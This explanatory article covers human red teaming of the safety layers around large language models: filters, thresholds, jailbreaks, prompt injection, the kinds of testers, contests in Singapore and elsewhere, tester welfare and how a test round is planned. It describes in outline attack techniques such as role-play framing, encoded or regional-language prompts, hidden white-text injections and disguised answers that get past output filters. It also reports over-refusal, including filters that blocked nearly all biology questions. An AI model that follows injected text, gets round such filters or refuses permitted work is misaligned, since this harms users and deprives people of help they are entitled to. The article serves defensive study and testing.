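# Human red teaming of the safety layers around large language models

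## Safety layers and why people are asked to attack them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to reply to whatever a user types. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Because the training text includes material on subjects such as poisons and computer break-ins, a capable model can also help someone do harm. The companies that offer these models therefore add safety layers. A safety layer is any single barrier between a user and harmful output, such as a trained tendency to refuse, a separate program that screens the conversation, or a rule for closing accounts. In red teaming, people attack these layers with the owner's permission so that the owner can fix weaknesses before someone hostile finds them.

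The term "red teaming" comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which the red side played the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed it for attacking a network on its owner's behalf, and Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* still gives that as the historical meaning. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft set up its own AI red team in 2018 to look for ordinary security holes and for ways of fooling the machine-learning systems of the day. Research groups at DeepMind and Anthropic published papers on red teaming language models in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT late that year led Microsoft's team to work on them too. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* dates the start of the practice to 2023, which fits its spread through industry better than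 the first research.

Red teaming safety layers matters more now that companies rely on those layers to make some models safe enough to release. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos because it feared how hackers would use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), and in June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards.

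### One request, layer by layer

A customer might ask the chatbot on a hardware shop's website which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The question is sensible, but someone who wanted to make toxic fumes would ask something similar.

The shop writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The instructions tell the model to talk about the shop's products, give safety warnings and leave medical advice to doctors. A system prompt only steers the model, which may follow it badly, and doesn't inspect or block anything. Even so, Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* recommends it as a mitigation (a change made to reduce a harm) for many kinds of problem.

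The customer's message then goes through an input filter. This content filter is a separate classifier that rates text for harm, at this stage using only the incoming text. Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft cloud service through which other firms use OpenAI's models, rates each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It returns an error if a prompt exceeds the limit, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. With Anthropic's Fable 5, a request that triggers a filter goes to a weaker model instead.

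If the message gets through, the model reads it together with the system prompt and the conversation so far. The company has trained the model to decline harmful requests. This refusal training is part of the model itself, so there is no separate program to switch on or off. It also allows the model to answer only part of a request. The model can tell the customer which bottles to keep apart and leave out anything about producing fumes on purpose, whereas a filter acts on the whole message.

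An output filter then checks the answer, and what it can catch depends on whether it also sees the prompt. Anthropic's first system had one filter for prompts and another that saw only the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get past this system by having the model write its answer in a disguised form that looked harmless without the question. The replacement filter checks the prompt and answer together. A later version adds a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and works on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing.

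Many services stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. An output filter can then cut an answer off midway, but the customer keeps whatever has already appeared. With streaming off, Azure usually returns none of a filtered answer.

The last layer is logging and account action. A filter works on one message or one conversation, while logs can cover everything an account has sent, so a slow search for a weak spot may show up only in the logs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends users after repeated suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans them if the requests continue. In the worst cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to come back under a new account. These measures make looking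 for a harmful answer slower and riskier, but they don't stop the first one.

Companies use several safety layers because each one lets some harmful content through, an approach known in security as defence in depth. Some failures have mundane causes. For example, if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the application has to check the response for an error message saying so.

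### A filter's score and its threshold

A filter typically produces a score, and the company picks the threshold above which the system blocks the text. In OpenAI's moderation service, the score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more confidence that the text breaks the rules. The score is not a probability, according to a forum answer in Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* that cites OpenAI's documentation, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such messages are harmful.

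Some invented scores illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose the filter gives a blunt request for poison gas a score of 0.95, the same request inside an innocent-looking story 0.55, and the customer's question about cleaners 0.45. With the threshold at 0.8, the filter blocks only the blunt request. At 0.5 it also blocks the disguised one, and at 0.4 it blocks the customer's question too.

Real traffic has far more messages, and the scores of harmful and harmless ones overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. If the filter flags a message when its score $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$, its false-positive rate is $P(s > t \mid \text{harmless})$ and its miss rate is $P(s \le t \mid \text{harmful})$. As $t$ falls, the false-positive rate rises or stays the same, and the miss rate falls or stays the same. A disguise gets a harmful request past the filter by bringing its score down to $t$ or lower,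 which is harder when $t$ is low.

Blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal. Azure's settings are easy to misread here. Customers choose a severity threshold of low, medium or high, and "low" is the strictest because it blocks everything from low severity upwards. The default is medium, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

An early prototype of Anthropic's filters withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it also refused a great many harmless requests. The updated version added refusals on 0.38% of harmless requests, and its successor reduced this to 0.05%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Per million harmless requests, that is a drop from 3,800 added refusals to 500. Almost any filter looks strong if it can refuse freely, so a fair comparison sets the same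 refusal rate for each filter first. When Cunningham and colleagues compared two designs, they set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of a public collection of chats, then brought in the attackers.

Running filters in sequence eases the tradeoff between missing harmful traffic and blocking harmless traffic. In one design, a first filter that needs little computing screens everything and sends about a tenth of the traffic to a slower, more accurate one. The first filter can use a low threshold because a false alarm there uses some extra computing without the user noticing.

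Anthropic chose to make Fable 5 over-refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway, which Anthropic made much wider than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure counts sessions and includes correct alarms as well as false ones, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05%. The safeguards affected biology most, blocking almost all queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" got a response from the weaker model, though the same question soon worked normally.

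In August 2026 an update cut these biology diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic rewrote the rules defining what the filter should catch, made new training data from them and retrained the filter. Simply loosening the filter's threshold would have let more dangerous requests through along with the harmless ones. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally fires on harmful material but published no miss rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came without letting more harmful requests through.

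Over-refusal can come from the model as well as from filters. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a harmless request as refused whichever layer was responsible, since the user gets no answer either way. One defence in the study was a prompt that primes the model to refuse. This prompt blocks nothing itself, but 39 of 100 harmless requests went unanswered when it was used, compared with 8 for the undefended model.

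### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safety layers should block. For example, a recipe site's chatbot might have instructions to discuss only cooking, so it refuses to write a film review. A user could jailbreak it by asking for a scene in which a chef reviews the film while chopping onions.

If a prompt that gets a chatbot playing a chef to give tax advice also gets it to give chess openings, with only the topic swapped, it is close to a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain. Anthropic treats universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind, because a narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and doesn't help the attacker with the next question. Definitions of "universal" differ. Cunningham and colleagues require consistent success on a majority of the target questions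 in a domain. Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical rewriting, trivial to carry out, that turns a question into a prompt and gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. An attack can meet the first definition but not the stricter second one, so a report of "no universal jailbreak" needs to state its definition.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Somebody hides an instruction in material that the model will read, and the model follows it. In a harmless case, a web page with a pancake recipe might also contain, in white letters on a white background, a line telling any AI assistant to end its summary with a limerick. A user who asks for a summary then gets a limerick too. This works because models often have trouble telling their instructions apart from the material they are working on. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a serious case, in which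 a scammer's email makes a mail-summarising assistant show its owner a malicious link. Azure has separate filters for jailbreaks and injected instructions, but Microsoft turns on only the jailbreak filter by default.

### Finding, measuring, fixing, checking

Making a model safer involves four jobs with different methods, though people often call all of them "red teaming". The recipe site example illustrates each job, again with invented numbers.

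| Activity | Question | On the recipe site |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | How can it fail? | A tester gets a film review through the chef scene |
| Measurement | How often does it fail? | Staff try 200 variations of the scene, and 120 work |
| Mitigation | What change would reduce the failures? | Engineers retrain the filter on scenes of this kind |
| Verification | Did the change work? | Staff try old and new variations, and check that ordinary cooking questions still get answers |

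The testers then attack the repaired system again. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these repeated rounds break-fix cycles, and they warn that a mitigation can introduce new risks. At Microsoft, the red team only finds the problems, and product teams fix them. Microsoft's guidance for Azure customers divides the work slightly differently, into identify, measure, mitigate and operate. It includes verification in the mitigation stage, as an instruction to repeat the measurement. Verification probably deserves its own name, because a team that has just shipped a fix can easily assume that it works.

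People most often confuse the first two rows. A tester who collects forty harmful answers in an afternoon was hunting for them, so the count gives almost no indication of how often ordinary users would see one. Microsoft asks red teams to explain this in their reports so that nobody reads the examples as a rate. A low rate doesn't cancel a finding either, because, as NVIDIA points out, even one failure shows that the failure is possible.

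Fable 5 went through the cycle publicly within its first month. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model on June 12, three days after launch. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then tested weaker models, found that they could do the same things, and concluded that the jailbreak was minor. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned on July 1. Anthropic disclosed that the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It gave no success rate for the technique before the fix, and the 99% figure does not measure how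 well the filter blocks other techniques.

Red teaming also differs from benchmarking, which measures models by giving them a fixed set of prompts and scoring the replies in a fixed way. A benchmark is easy to repeat and lets anyone compare several models on the same questions, but it can test only for harms that its writers had already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into this limit whenever a model gained a new ability. For instance, to find out whether a persuasive model could run a telephone scam, they connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration.

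A low benchmark score reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score shows little because a developer can patch a model against public prompts or train on them. Human red teaming and benchmarks still inform each other. For example, NVIDIA adds exploits found by people to garak, an open-source tool that replays them against other models and reports on more than 120 categories of vulnerability.

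## Who the testers are and what each kind of specialist does

Attacking safety layers involves three tasks: writing harmful requests that a model ought to refuse, trying to get them answered, and judging whether the answers would help someone do harm. One tester can do all three, but they require different skills. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot must never encourage a customer to exceed a safe dose. A pharmacist knows which medicines to ask about and can spot a dangerous answer that looks reasonable. Someone who has spent years getting chatbots to break their rules is more likely to get an answer, but may not notice that the dose in it is ten times too high.

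Published work draws on roughly seven kinds of tester, and one person may belong to several.

| Tester | What they notice that others tend to miss | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specialist | Whether a request makes scientific sense and an answer would work | Writing, judging |
| Security engineer | Weak points in the software around the model | Attacking, and all three tasks in cybersecurity |
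| Experienced jailbreaker | Which disguises get past refusals and filters | Attacking |
| Social scientist | Kinds of prejudice missing from a general list of harms | Writing, judging |
| Speaker of another language | Safety layers that work in English and fail elsewhere | Attacking, judging |
| Ordinary user | Failures that happen without any attack | Writing everyday requests, judging offence |
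| Outside or government tester | Problems that a developer has reasons to overlook | Any task, where independence matters |

OpenAI picks a different mix of specialists for each model, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). For the language model GPT-4, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and biased images.

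### Domain specialists

A badly written request makes the rest of the test useless. No answer to a request can be harmful if the request makes no scientific sense, and a model that answers a harmless request hasn't failed.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, brought in specialists when it tested the leading models of four companies in the summer of 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team divided each of five fields into six subfields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbroken language model generated 15 candidate requests for each subfield, then removed stated intentions and innocent-sounding framing from them. Three other models rated the results, and the team chose six requests per subfield, or 180 in all.

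Only then did the specialists come in, through two outside firms. Two of them independently rated each request on three criteria:

- whether it was scientifically reasonable
- whether it would serve harm beyond ordinary dual use, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications
- whether someone could make it sound benign without changing what it asked for

The paper's example of a request that fails the last criterion is a question about getting a gun to shoot a crowd, which without the stated purpose is only a question about getting a gun. When a request fell short on any criterion, the team revised it using the specialists' suggestions, so the specialists worked more as editors than as authors. The test included another 180 requests that openly state their harmful purpose. Specialists did not rate these because they were more plainly harmful.

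The two raters mostly agreed, but in chemistry and explosives they partly disagreed about whether requests were viable and how harmful they were. In most of these cases, both still gave at least a medium rating. Timm and colleagues suspect the raters disagreed because the same materials and procedures are used in teaching, industry and safety work, which makes a request with no stated purpose hard to interpret.

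Such disagreement can distort a test in either direction. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a field, or 75%. If eight of the chemistry requests are actually harmless and the model answers them, the jailbreak needs to work on only 46 of the 64 harmful ones, or 72%, and the model looks slightly weaker than it is. If those eight are instead chemical nonsense and never produce a usable answer, the jailbreak needs to work on 54 of the other 64, or 84%, and the model looks stronger than it is. Eight doubtful requests could change the result in a borderline case, but they hardly matter when dozens of jailbreaks work on a model.

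Timm and colleagues rely on the high threshold and the openly harmful requests mixed in to keep this noise from changing their conclusions. They also point out that without a jailbreak every model refused almost all the chemistry and explosives requests and classed them as harmful. This last argument is weaker, because models and their filters also refuse harmless requests, as Fable 5 did with biology. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a chemist would find the request sinister. The noise probably has little effect on comparisons between models, because every model faced the same requests. The bigger risk is that a developer who retrains a filter until it blocks all 72 requests may also block ordinary chemistry lessons.

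Automated graders scored the answers, and five members of FAR.AI's red team, none of them specialists in these fields, labelled 600 by hand to check the graders. For technical requests, their instructions were to count an answer as a success if it was specific enough for a specialist to check. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge, so a success in this test means the model gave detailed, relevant instructions that may or may not work. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is.

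### Jailbreakers and security engineers

FAR.AI had one veteran red-teamer assemble 500 attacks by hand from 67 techniques, choosing personas, encodings and follow-up questions that tend to work. These attacks did better than random combinations, but they also reflect one person's habits. FAR.AI limited this by having the red-teamer spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies.

Jailbreakers are good at finding gaps between what a rule forbids and what a filter recognises. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E systems used what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms to get sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. But jailbreaking experience is hard to verify. When Anthropic recruited people to attack its first filter system, it asked applicants to describe themselves as newcomers, part-time hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters. It invited 405 people,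 most of whom said they had jailbroken models before.

Security engineers look beyond the model to the application built around it. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, held a capture-the-flag contest, a format borrowed from security engineering in which players try to extract a secret string that the organisers have hidden in a system. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven simulated applications, each with one hidden string. More than 80 testers from 14 countries took part, with backgrounds in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. All of them extracted at least one string in English and one in their regional language, but only six extracted every string in both languages.

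This format removes the judging task, because the hidden string either leaks or it doesn't. But it tests only for leaks, and can't be used to decide whether a paragraph is racist, for example.

### Social scientists and members of the groups harmed

For harms such as hate speech, the judge's own background may affect the result. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. In January 2024 they had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a model. Each attacker chose the topic but received generated instructions that named a rule to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the rest.

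DeepMind normally had members of the targeted group do the judging as well, and had outsiders rate some of the conversations for comparison. Members found that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 39%. (The paper's running text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables contradict this.) Most of the gap comes from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

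Matching made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. Members broke the rule they were aiming at in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could again be due to chance. The researchers had expected members to know the usual insults better and so produce more realistic attacks. Members' attacks may still have been more realistic.

The written explanations suggest what outsiders overlook. Members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to accept an answer that carried a disclaimer, and to object when the model merely failed to contradict a user's offensive remark. This doesn't prove that members judge more accurately, because there is no outside standard to check them against. Weidinger and colleagues argue partly from legitimacy, saying that the people a slur targets should have the first say on whether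 it is a slur.

DeepMind also treated disagreement differently from FAR.AI, which rewrote the requests that failed its review. In STAR, two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations in their own fields. The method depends on finding the right people, and DeepMind couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. All the participants lived in the United States and worked in English.

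Social scientists can also change what a test looks for. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers an earlier contest, which IMDA ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. The contest involved 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asian countries. Before anyone attacked a model, they discussed a standard American benchmark of social bias and voted on the three kinds of prejudice that mattered most in their own countries. The Indian group chose caste, which the benchmark doesn't cover. The Vietnamese group chose age, meaning prejudice against the young, because Vietnamese society gives older people more respect.

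The specialists also found that flattering questions worked especially well. When asked which province has the prettiest people, a model would often name one, though it might have been less likely to answer a question about the ugliest. The outsiders in STAR also tended to miss flattering stereotypes, so a team without local judges could easily record such answers as harmless.

### Speakers of other languages

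Weidinger and colleagues point out that most red teaming takes place in English, and both Singapore contests were meant to correct that. In the first, 69.4% of the successful attacks were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. These shares don't measure how likely an attempt in each language was to succeed, and IMDA concedes that the testers' command of the languages had some influence on the results.

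The 2026 contest measured success per attempt. Testers faced the same seven applications in English and in a regional language.

| Kind of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing that hides the intent | 48% | 59% |
| Encoded or unusually written text | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or custom | 38% | 26% |
| Wrapping the request in another task | 46% | 47% |

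GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports far better security in English, but the figures strongly support this only for encoded or unusually written text. Wrapping the request in another task worked equally well in both languages, and appeals to authority worked better in English. Testers who had solved a puzzle in one language may also have found it easier to solve in the other. Both underlying models were fairly small, so the figures may not apply to the strongest chatbots.

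The contest does show clearly how much the weaknesses vary by language. Vietnamese testers quickly found a gap in their language and finished the easy puzzles within half an hour, but the same approach didn't work as well in other languages, such as Malay. After an application had blocked an indirect request in English, Cambodian testers got a password out of it by writing in Khmer and posing as language learners. The two requests used different pretexts, so the pretext may have mattered as much as the language.

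A speaker of the language can also try mixtures of languages or scripts that a translated test set would leave out. Testers of a Thai bank's chatbot for staff benefits tried Thai, Thai in Latin letters, English, and a mix of Thai and English, according to GovInsider. In one of the Thai tests, the chatbot named particular shares in a way that staff could have taken as investment advice.

### Ordinary users, outsiders and officials

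Professional attackers look for problems where they expect them, which is often not where ordinary users run into them. Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with two earlier collections of attacks, one from Anthropic and one from a contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, and with real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory. They sorted samples of all four into twenty groups by topic. Requests for advice and recommendations were the largest group among the flagged conversations, with 954 of 3,165, but accounted for only 52 of STAR's 3,976 conversations, 20 of Anthropic's 3,767 and 16 of DEF CON's 3,883. Not every flagged conversation is a safety failure, since a user may simply have disliked the advice.

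One remedy is to have testers behave like ordinary users. In its 2024 contest, IMDA told them to avoid hacking tricks and ask what a normal person might ask. Besides the 54 specialists, 308 people took part online. Reviewers accepted 60% of the biased answers that the specialists reported and 61% of those from the online participants. People may therefore not need much specialist training to recognise a biased answer, though the online group had twelve days and the specialists had only half a day.

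Outsiders are also more likely to find something that nobody had planned for. Red teamers testing OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues add that outsiders bring independence, and people trust an assessment more when the company hasn't assessed itself. They still consider employees useful, because employees can start earlier and can work on material that the company can't share for legal or commercial reasons.

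It is hard to establish how these groups divide the work in practice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) identified 107 red-teaming datasets and code collections. Universities alone produced 39 of them, partnerships between universities and companies 34, companies alone 19 and open-source communities 15. The researchers then interviewed 22 practitioners, all of whom had a computer science background. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to talk, so commercial teams are probably under-represented.

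*Organization Matters* (2025) drew on interviews with 15 people: six inside technology companies, five university researchers, two employees of independent red-teaming firms and two people on government projects. Only one was a domain expert, in risk and crisis management. Neither this sample nor the earlier one is representative, but together they suggest that computer scientists do much of the work without experts from other fields.

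### Pay, loyalties and what testers know

DeepMind paid STAR's participants by the hour, at or above the local living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. They spent 1,614 hours attacking, or about 12 minutes per conversation, and about as long judging. A bounty pays only for success, so testers will sensibly start with known weak spots. This works well for finding out whether a defence can be broken at all, but less well for a broad survey of harms. Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewards for easily recognised harms can drive testers towards the same few weaknesses.

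Singapore's first contest shows how scoring shapes results. IMDA wanted material for a benchmark of single questions, so it gave three points for a success with one prompt, two for two prompts and one for three, and asked testers not to go beyond three. A single prompt was enough in 86.1% of the successes. DeepMind encouraged STAR's testers to take 10 to 15 turns, and their conversations averaged 16.4. Neither number is a good measure of how much effort it takes to draw out a biased answer, because the testers were largely following instructions. IMDA also gave bonus points for covering several kinds of bias and for original approaches, to discourage people from repeating one trick. The 2026 contest rewarded speed instead, by lowering the value of each puzzle as more people solved it.

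Employees who own shares in the developer also stand to gain from a successful launch, which a long list of serious findings could delay. Outside contractors hold no shares but may hope for another contract. Ahmad and colleagues note that many outside experts have research or business projects on the side, and that seeing a model before its release can give them an unfair advantage over competitors.

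Government involvement doesn't guarantee impartial testing. IMDA describes itself as both a regulator and a developer of the digital economy. AI Singapore, the institute that nominated the country's testers in 2026, had also built one of the two models under attack. The testers didn't know which model they were attacking, which made favouritism harder. In 2024 IMDA used codenames so that a model's reputation wouldn't influence testers' expectations.

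Hiding the name of a model is different from hiding how its defences work. OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the existing safeguards, and IMDA taught its 2026 testers how such applications are built and let them practise on a sample. What testers know affects how to interpret a failed attack. A tester who knows that an output filter doesn't receive the prompt, as in Anthropic's first system, will get the model to disguise its answers from the start, while one who doesn't know may spend days finding this out. If only uninformed testers have attacked a defence, its strength may depend partly on secrecy, which ends once somebody publishes the design.

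### What the work does to testers

Testers have to read what they get a model to produce. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare the job with content moderation, which means reviewing material that users post online. The main difference is that red-teamers help create the material they read, and may spend hours writing as a white supremacist, for example. Interview studies and press reports cited in the paper describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness among red-teamers. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

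Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not be enough to protect testers from stress. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they had to give electric shocks to a character they knew was artificial. The reaction was weaker but still present when the character communicated only by text.

No one knows how many red-teamers come to harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the question, and in an early Anthropic study the testers felt positive about their tasks. There is better data on content moderators. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, between a quarter and a third of moderators in two surveys had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material every day reported more distress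 and more symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. Limiting exposure is therefore a sensible precaution, although a survey can't prove that exposure caused the difference.

Organisers of red teaming commonly offer content warnings, breaks, the right to opt out, mood checks and a choice of topics. STAR included rest and opt-out steps, and OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Few of these measures have direct evidence to support them, and the evidence that exists comes from content moderators.

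A study that Pendse and colleagues cite found less distress among moderators who talked to colleagues and among those who had access to mental health services. Moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but counselling may still help, since the people who seek it may be the ones who feel worst. Moderators have also said they feared that the counsellor would be upset or would report back to their employer. Confidentiality agreements can make it harder for red-teamers to talk about their work, since they typically cover the weaknesses that testers discover. Pendse and colleagues suggest that such agreements may leave testers free to discuss how the work made them feel, even with people at other companies.

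Resilience training has weaker support. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators in a training programme run by their employer, the outsourcing company TaskUs. Secondary traumatic stress didn't change significantly. Among the 131 people with data from all three stages, the average went from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, where anything up to 22 counts as low. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction with the work fell slightly. The researchers work for TaskUs. The company also screens applicants for psychological suitability, and the study had no comparison group, so the moderators might have done equally well without the training.

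Changing what moderators see has produced mixed results. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring and image filters reduced negative feelings without slowing moderators down. This could help people who test image generators, but there is no obvious equivalent for text, because testers must read it to judge it. In another study, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress afterwards. This is some evidence against Pendse and colleagues' proposal to remind red-teamers periodically of the pleasant and inventive things people make with AI.

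Their other proposals borrow from actors, therapists and war photographers. Actors use small routines to return to themselves after playing a disturbing character, and red-teamers might do the same by keeping a separate username or computer profile for attacks. Managers could vary the assignments and tell testers which safety features came out of their work. These ideas are inexpensive and plausible but untested on red-teamers. Many testers work on short contracts without an employer's health insurance, so they may have no access to professional care.

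## Planning and running a round of testing

In a round of red teaming, a team attacks a chosen version of a system for a limited time, records what happens and reports to the people who can fix it. Microsoft publishes a short planning guide for companies that build products on language models. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar process in 15 steps and takes much more from computer security. The two procedures overlap a lot, but Microsoft has testers explore the system first and list harms based on what they find, while the Japanese institute has them analyse what could go wrong before anyone types a prompt.

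Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot on a model rented from another company, adds a system prompt and filters, and lets the chatbot look up product leaflets and customers' orders. The findings about this chatbot described below are invented.

### Choosing what to attack

Testers can send prompts to the model through its programming interface (API) or type into the finished chatbot as a customer would. They can have the mitigations on or off in either case. Microsoft uses "base model" for the model underneath a product, but elsewhere the term often means a model that has not yet been trained to refuse requests. Anyone who uses the term in a report should therefore explain which kind of model the testers had.

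| Target | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Model through the API, filters off | What the model produces when no filter intervenes | Whether a customer could ever see it |
| Model through the API, filters on | Gaps in the filters that come with the model | Problems with the pharmacy's own instructions, leaflets and order records |
| Chatbot through its real interface, mitigations off | Problems that the application adds to the model | How much the mitigations help |
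| Chatbot through its real interface, mitigations on | What a customer can get | Which layer stopped a failed attack |

Suppose testers spend a week asking a pharmacy's finished chatbot about overdoses and never get a dangerous answer. The model may be handling these questions well, or it may be producing dangerous doses that the output filter catches every time. In the second case, those answers could reach customers once somebody loosens the filter to reduce over-refusal. Sending the same prompts with the filter off would show which explanation is right. But testing the model through the API can't reveal whether the chatbot shows one customer another customer's prescriptions, because the model has no access to the order records there.

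Microsoft suggests testing the base model first, since the results help a team decide which mitigations to build, and then testing successive versions of the product with and without those mitigations. It prefers testing through the production interface wherever possible because that comes closest to real use. A team that tested elsewhere should name the endpoint (the address where testers reached the system) and consider repeating the tests on the production version later. A test endpoint may have an older filter or a different system prompt, so a finding there might not apply to the real product.

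When testing for the gravest harms, a company may remove safety layers on purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, an industry body's collection of cases, describes how Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists over six months in 2023. The company taught them to jailbreak its model and gave them a special interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement. This was a sensible way to find out what the model knew, but it could not show how long an ordinary account could have kept asking before Anthropic closed it. OpenAI gave the 41 outside specialists who tested GPT-4 both early versions of the model and versions with unfinished mitigations, so they could test both as they developed.

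The team also decides how much to tell the testers. In black-box testing, the testers know nothing about the inside of the system, like most outside attackers. In white-box testing, they get its design and can, for example, tailor an attack to the wording of the system prompt. The pharmacy can open up its own software to testers but not the rented model, so its round would combine the two approaches. The Japan AI Safety Institute expects such combinations to be common.

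### Preparing the system and the people

An attack on a live service can slow it down for customers and flood the security staff with alarms. If the system learns from its users' messages, hostile prompts can also leave it worse, so the team needs to know in advance whether it can restore the original state. Testing on a separate copy avoids these problems, but the copy may behave differently from the live system.

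The Japanese institute lets red teams ask for some alarms and protections to be switched off during the test. This is practical, but it changes the system being tested. For example, if the pharmacy exempts the testers' accounts from suspension, the round can't show whether suspension works.

Before the round starts, the red team and the system's managers agree on when to stop, whom to call if something breaks and how to repair it. They also prepare for a real attack during the exercise, which staff could mistake for part of the test. If testers find something urgent and critical, they tell the people responsible at once instead of waiting for the report. A team that rents its model must also follow the supplier's terms, which may limit the number of queries.

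Microsoft's guide focuses more on the testers' needs. It recommends written instructions that cover the purpose of the round, how to reach the product, which problems to look for, how long to spend and how to record results. Organisers should be available to help with access and should remind testers when their records fall behind. Testers who try ordinary uses may need less time than those who attack the product.

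### Open-ended probing, then guided probing

In Microsoft's procedure, testers begin without a list of harms, trying whatever occurs to them and documenting anything problematic. The team then turns the findings into a list of harms with definitions and examples, and gives it to testers to guide later rounds.

The pharmacy's managers might expect dangerous doses and leaked prescriptions. In the open-ended round, a tester describes the symptoms of a stroke, and the chatbot recommends a headache tablet. Nobody had thought of that, so the team adds an entry:

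- **Harm:** delayed emergency care
- **Definition:** the customer describes symptoms that call for an ambulance, and the chatbot does not advise calling one before anything else
- **Example:** the conversation about the stroke

The definition settles borderline cases in advance. An answer that recommends the tablet and mentions an ambulance in its last line counts as a failure, and two testers who see one should record it the same way.

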